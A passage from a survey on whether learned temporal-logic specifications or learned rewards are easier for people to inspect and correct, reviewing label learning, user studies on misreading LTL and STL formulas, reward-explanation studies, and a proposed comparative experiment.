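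On the patrol task, asking questions reduced the average running time from about two hours to one, but the learner needs the exact probability of each action after the chosen histories. With a human demonstrator, someone would have to recreate each history many times to estimate these probabilities. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method.

The learned labels also apply only to individual cells. The solver may infer that a certain cell dries the robot, but this does not help the robot find a drying tile on another grid. A formula that uses *brown* transfers because the robot can recognise the colour on any grid. Shehab and colleagues suggest learning labels from perceptual data, perhaps with pretrained models, which would let learned labels transfer too.

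Dewidar and Umili use a neural network to assign labels, so it can in principle label places that the robot has not visited. Their system learns from the rewards it receives while exploring, not from demonstrations. For each observation, the network gives a probability to each possible symbol. The system then updates its probabilities for the automaton's states:

qₜ = Σⱼ pⱼ (qₜ₋₁ Tⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of symbol j, Tⱼ is the transition matrix for that symbol, and qₜ gives the probability of each automaton state. Suppose the robot is certainly wet and the network assigns probability 0.9 to the symbol for drying and 0.1 to a symbol that changes nothing. The robot is then dry with probability 0.9. Because these quantities vary continuously, the system can use gradients to adjust the symbols, transitions and predicted rewards together.

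Dewidar and Umili tested the system on navigation tasks, using either the robot's coordinates or 64-by-64-pixel images. The system generally earned more reward during training than recurrent neural networks did. Its advantage was clearest on tasks with something to avoid. They attribute this to the immediate negative reward for each violation, which a learner trained only on careful demonstrations would not receive. Dewidar and Umili also gave the system the true number of symbols, five, which a designer would often not know.

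### Symbols without names

Learned symbols make an automaton harder to interpret. On a 16-cell grid, a reader can see from a map of the labels that label 2 marks the pickup point. If a neural network assigns labels to images, the reader has to examine many images to find out what each symbol covers. In the rule "Don't recharge until symbol 3", symbol 3 might cover only brown tiles or also dark shadows, and the automaton would look the same either way. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that learning propositions from raw sensor data may make their method less interpretable.

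Dewidar and Umili argue that their system is more explainable than a recurrent network because an automaton is finite and compact. But their experiments measure reward, and the system earned almost the same reward with 5 automaton states as with 30. High reward is therefore not evidence that the automaton is small enough to understand or that its symbols match concepts people use.

Naming the propositions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Olivieri and colleagues argue that treating the labelling function as a black box makes the formula less interpretable. They instead write each proposition as a mathematical condition that a solver can check. In their warehouse example, a single condition requires the robot to be within a certain distance of an object that has a particular ID and a weight below 10. The grid's designer could define "dry" in the same way, as a moisture reading below 5 per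 cent. A reader could then inspect the definition, although the robot would need a moisture sensor and someone would still have to choose the threshold.

Code written by a language model can give a familiar name the wrong definition. A function called "is_dry" might return true only while the robot is on a brown tile. The rule "recharge only if dry" would look correct, but the robot could never satisfy it, because it is no longer on brown when it reaches a yellow tile to recharge. A designer could find this error by running the function on a dry robot that has just stepped off a brown tile.

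## Studies of people reading formulas and rewards

One defence of temporal logic is that, although a learner will sometimes return the wrong formula, a person can read the formula and correct the mistake before the robot acts, which she could not do with a learned reward. Experiments with human readers give this claim little support. People can often say what a short formula means, but they are poor at judging whether it rules out everything it should. Fewer studies have looked at rewards, and they suggest that people can understand a reward with a few named features.

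### The accountability argument

Arnold and colleagues observe that when we judge people, we ask what they intended, what reasons they had, which norm they were following and what they would have done in other circumstances. A robot standing in a queue might have to explain how it learned to queue, that it wants a ticket, or how a queue works. Arnold and colleagues argue that IRL cannot support such explanations because it contains no rules or values that someone can look up and change. They propose storing norms explicitly, perhaps in temporal logic, so that the robot can cite the norm it followed and people can correct it in ordinary language.

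Arnold and colleagues give the example of an agent in a shop. It can buy a trinket for 30 dollars that is worth 60 to it, or steal the trinket and risk a penalty of 100. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better choice if that chance is below 30 per cent. An IRL learner that watches such agents will learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem, but say that the opacity of IRL makes the result harder to repair.

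With explicit norms, a designer can make the repair by adding "never leave with a trinket you haven't paid for". But a designer can repair a reward with named features in much the same way, by adding a large penalty for leaving without paying. The objection is stronger against a reward computed by a neural network, though it also applies to a formula with unnamed symbols learned by a network. Arnold and colleagues present no experiments with people, so they don't show how well anyone can use an explicit norm to find a mistake.

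### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Someone inspecting a learned goal has to read it correctly, predict the behaviour it will produce, and notice if that behaviour differs from what they wanted. Researchers use "interpretable" for all three, but a person can succeed at one and fail at another.

Suppose a learner returns this version of the drying rule:

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ P brown)

A reader correctly translates the formula as "whenever the robot recharges after touching water, it has been on a drying tile". She predicts that a robot that falls into the water will go to a brown tile and then a yellow one, which it does on most maps, and she approves the rule.

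However, the formula doesn't require the drying to come after the water. A robot that crosses a brown tile, steps into water and then recharges while wet still satisfies it. The correct rule replaces "P brown" with "¬blue S brown". To notice the difference, the reader has to think of the sequence brown, blue, yellow, and an accurate translation doesn't prompt her to.

Predicting a robot's behavior from its reward is often harder than reading the reward. In the missing-charger example, the reward is easy to read, with 10 for each step on a charger and −2 for each step on lava. But the robot with this reward avoided lava on one map and crossed it on another. To foresee that, a reader would have to compare the discounted values of the routes on each map.

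### Common misreadings of temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand LTL. They collected questions and answers from 90 students on an applied logic course, then used the most revealing questions to test two later classes and a group of researchers. Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems, and all had used or studied LTL. The table shows how often their translations were wrong.

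| Direction | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common misreading concerned "until". Half of the 2021 class and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 gave at least one translation that treated "a until b" as true even if b never happens. On the grid, someone with this belief would wrongly think that a robot could obey the forward-looking drying rule, G(blue ⇒ (¬yellow U brown)), by staying in the water for ever. Some people wrongly assumed that a must become false when b becomes true.

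Others added or left out an "always". The formula red ⇒ X X X red requires only that if the light is red at the first step of a trace, it is also red three steps later. Several people, including four researchers, read it as a rule for every step.

"Eventually" also caused trouble. When asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one state, some people wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This formula means that the light is on at some point and never again after that, so the light can flash many times beforehand. The people who wrote it seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light is on.

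These error rates probably overstate the difficulty of ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that people had already often gotten wrong. On the other hand, the formulas were short and everyone tested had some training.

The results also suggest that people may find it harder to correct a formula than to inspect one. Inspecting a formula requires translating it into English, but correcting it requires translating back into logic, where the error rate was about twice as high. A designer who realises that a formula lets her robot recharge while wet could easily make a new mistake when rewriting the rule. Editing an existing formula may be easier than writing one from scratch, but Greenman and colleagues did not test this.

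### Judging whether a formula is good enough

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that temporal logic is interpretable. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three of them cited relevant social science, and none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

They then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a map and an STL formula for a game of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting any of the red players, who never moved. For each pair, the participant had to decide whether the formula was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

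On average, people answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would score 33 per cent, but half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

People leaned towards "valid", giving that answer more often than not both for valid formulas and for formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This error is especially serious in a safety check because it means approving formulas that should be rejected.

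In the experiment, some questions showed the raw formula, some showed it as indented English text, and others showed it as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot fully explain the difficulty, since participants also had trouble working out what the English version allowed.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with the score (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar. These people were very confident, and about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so a designer could not have found their mistakes by asking which answers they were sure of.

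Siu and colleagues warn against applying the 45 per cent figure directly to real robots. The game was new to every participant, and formal methods experts don't usually check specifications by hand. The task was also demanding, because a single losing plan makes a formula invalid. But the formulas were not especially long, at 17 to 49 symbols. The complete grid task has 17, counting each operator and each occurrence of a colour.

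### People reading rewards

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes a systematic way to test whether people understand a reward function that is a weighted sum of features. A designer can explain such a reward through its features, by showing all the weights, some of them, or a few broader concepts that combine several features. The designer can also explain it through behaviour, for instance by showing the robot's best and worst routes.

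They suggest four tests of understanding:

- The participant describes in her own words how the robot makes decisions.
- She picks the relevant features from a list and gives them weights.
- She chooses the best of several trajectories.
- She demonstrates what she thinks is the best trajectory.

The first two tests measure reading and the last two measure prediction. None of them measures whether a person would notice that the reward is wrong, because the robot's own reward defines the correct answer.

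People can also score well on the demonstration test despite a serious misunderstanding. The score is the fraction of the best possible reward that the person's route earns. On the first map of the missing-charger example, the safe route is worth 10.6 and the lava route 9.6, so someone who wrongly thinks the robot will cross the lava scores 0.91.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of reward explanations using several tests of understanding. Showing people the reward directly worked well whether it had few features or many, although more features increased workload and worsened understanding. Explanations that used broader concepts were the most effective alternative, and they also reduced workload when the reward was complex.

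These results suggest that people can inspect at least some learned rewards. A reward with three named features can be shown as a short table, and reading the table helps. The results are less reassuring about the large neural networks that many IRL methods use as rewards, because these have no short list of meaningful weights to display. Sanneman and Shah suggest explaining such rewards through behaviour instead.

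### Example traces, model checking and other aids

If people approve bad formulas because they stop checking once they find one good plan, making them work through examples might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people and a simpler game, in which a player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near an opponent. Each person judged ten formulas, choosing only between valid and invalid, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier 45 per cent.

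One group only judged the formulas. A second group had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the formula.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the formula only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
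| Drew routes with automatic checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. A rough 95 per cent interval for the gain from drawing and checking runs from −6 to 16 points. Even so, people spent about twice as long on the task for a modest improvement at best.

The routes people drew suggest why. In the group without checking, 34 per cent of the routes broke the formula, so many people had not understood what it allowed. But when a formula was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that satisfied it. To answer "valid", people had to draw three winning routes, and an invalid formula may allow many of these. On the grid, a reader could draw three routes through different tiles, all in the order blue, brown, yellow, and never think of the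 order brown, blue, yellow.

One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to lose. A model checker can do this kind of search automatically. It tests whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a formula and returns a counterexample if one does not. Given the correct drying rule, it could compare that rule with the learned one and immediately produce the counterexample brown, blue, yellow. But a designer who can write the correct rule doesn't need to learn it from demonstrations. Greenman and colleagues add that if the system and the formula contain the same mistake, no counterexample will reveal it.

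A program could instead take two plausible candidates from the learner, find a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and ask the designer whether that trace is acceptable. She would not have to read any logic. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend letting people choose among several specifications and showing them example runs. Hurley and colleagues suggest using STL's margins to generate traces that only just satisfy a formula, since these are likely to include the awkward cases. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, an MIT thesis, also suggests that showing people counterexamples could teach them about a robot's behaviour.

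*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, software that generates examples of what a user's formula means so that the user can revise it. The researchers used it while writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even with their background in logic. This was their impression rather than a measured improvement in accuracy.

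Better explanations in English may not be enough either. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested a system in which a language model explains learned logic programs. Its explanations received higher ratings than hand-written templates but, according to the title, did not suffice for the aim of making people measurably better at a task. The programs were not in temporal logic, but participants in the capture-the-flag study also preferred English without becoming significantly more accurate.

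Examples can expose a wrong reward as well as a wrong formula. If a learner cannot tell whether the lava penalty is 2 or 20, a program can find a map where the two penalties lead to different routes and show both routes to the designer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that compares a reward function with a person's ranking of trajectories. If the person ranks recharging dry above recharging wet but the reward function scores them equally, the mismatch reveals the error. This works only if the ranked trajectories include one where the robot is wet.

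### A direct comparison of formulas and rewards

None of these studies gave people a formula and a reward for the same task. Their results are also hard to compare, because participants in the capture-the-flag studies judged whether a formula achieved a stated goal, while the reward studies tested whether people understood the robot's reward.

A fair experiment could use the coloured grid and give every participant the same description of the intended task. One group would then see a learned formula, another would see a reward machine with "dry" and "wet" states, and a control group would see only recordings of the robot. The formula and the reward machine would use the same colour names, so that neither group had a better vocabulary or more memory to work with.

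About half of the learned goals would contain a deliberate error, such as a missing drying rule or an unnecessary ban on water. Participants would say what the goal means, draw the robot's route on a new map, and decide whether the goal matches the description. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an earlier prediction test, in which 124 people saw different explanations of an agent playing a strategy game and were scored on how accurately they predicted its actions.

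A lava penalty that is too small has no direct equivalent in a formula, so the experimenters would need to match errors by their effect, choosing ones that cause equally bad behaviour on an equal share of maps. They would also need to report missed errors separately from false alarms, because a participant who approves everything would be right half the time. If scores varied as much as they did in the two STL studies, the experiment would need roughly 35 to 65 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 10 points.

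Participants who found an error would then try to fix it, and the experimenters would run the robot on the repaired goal. In a harder version, participants would get no task description. Each would demonstrate a task of their own and inspect what the learner inferred, so they would have to notice for themselves any requirement their demonstrations had left out.
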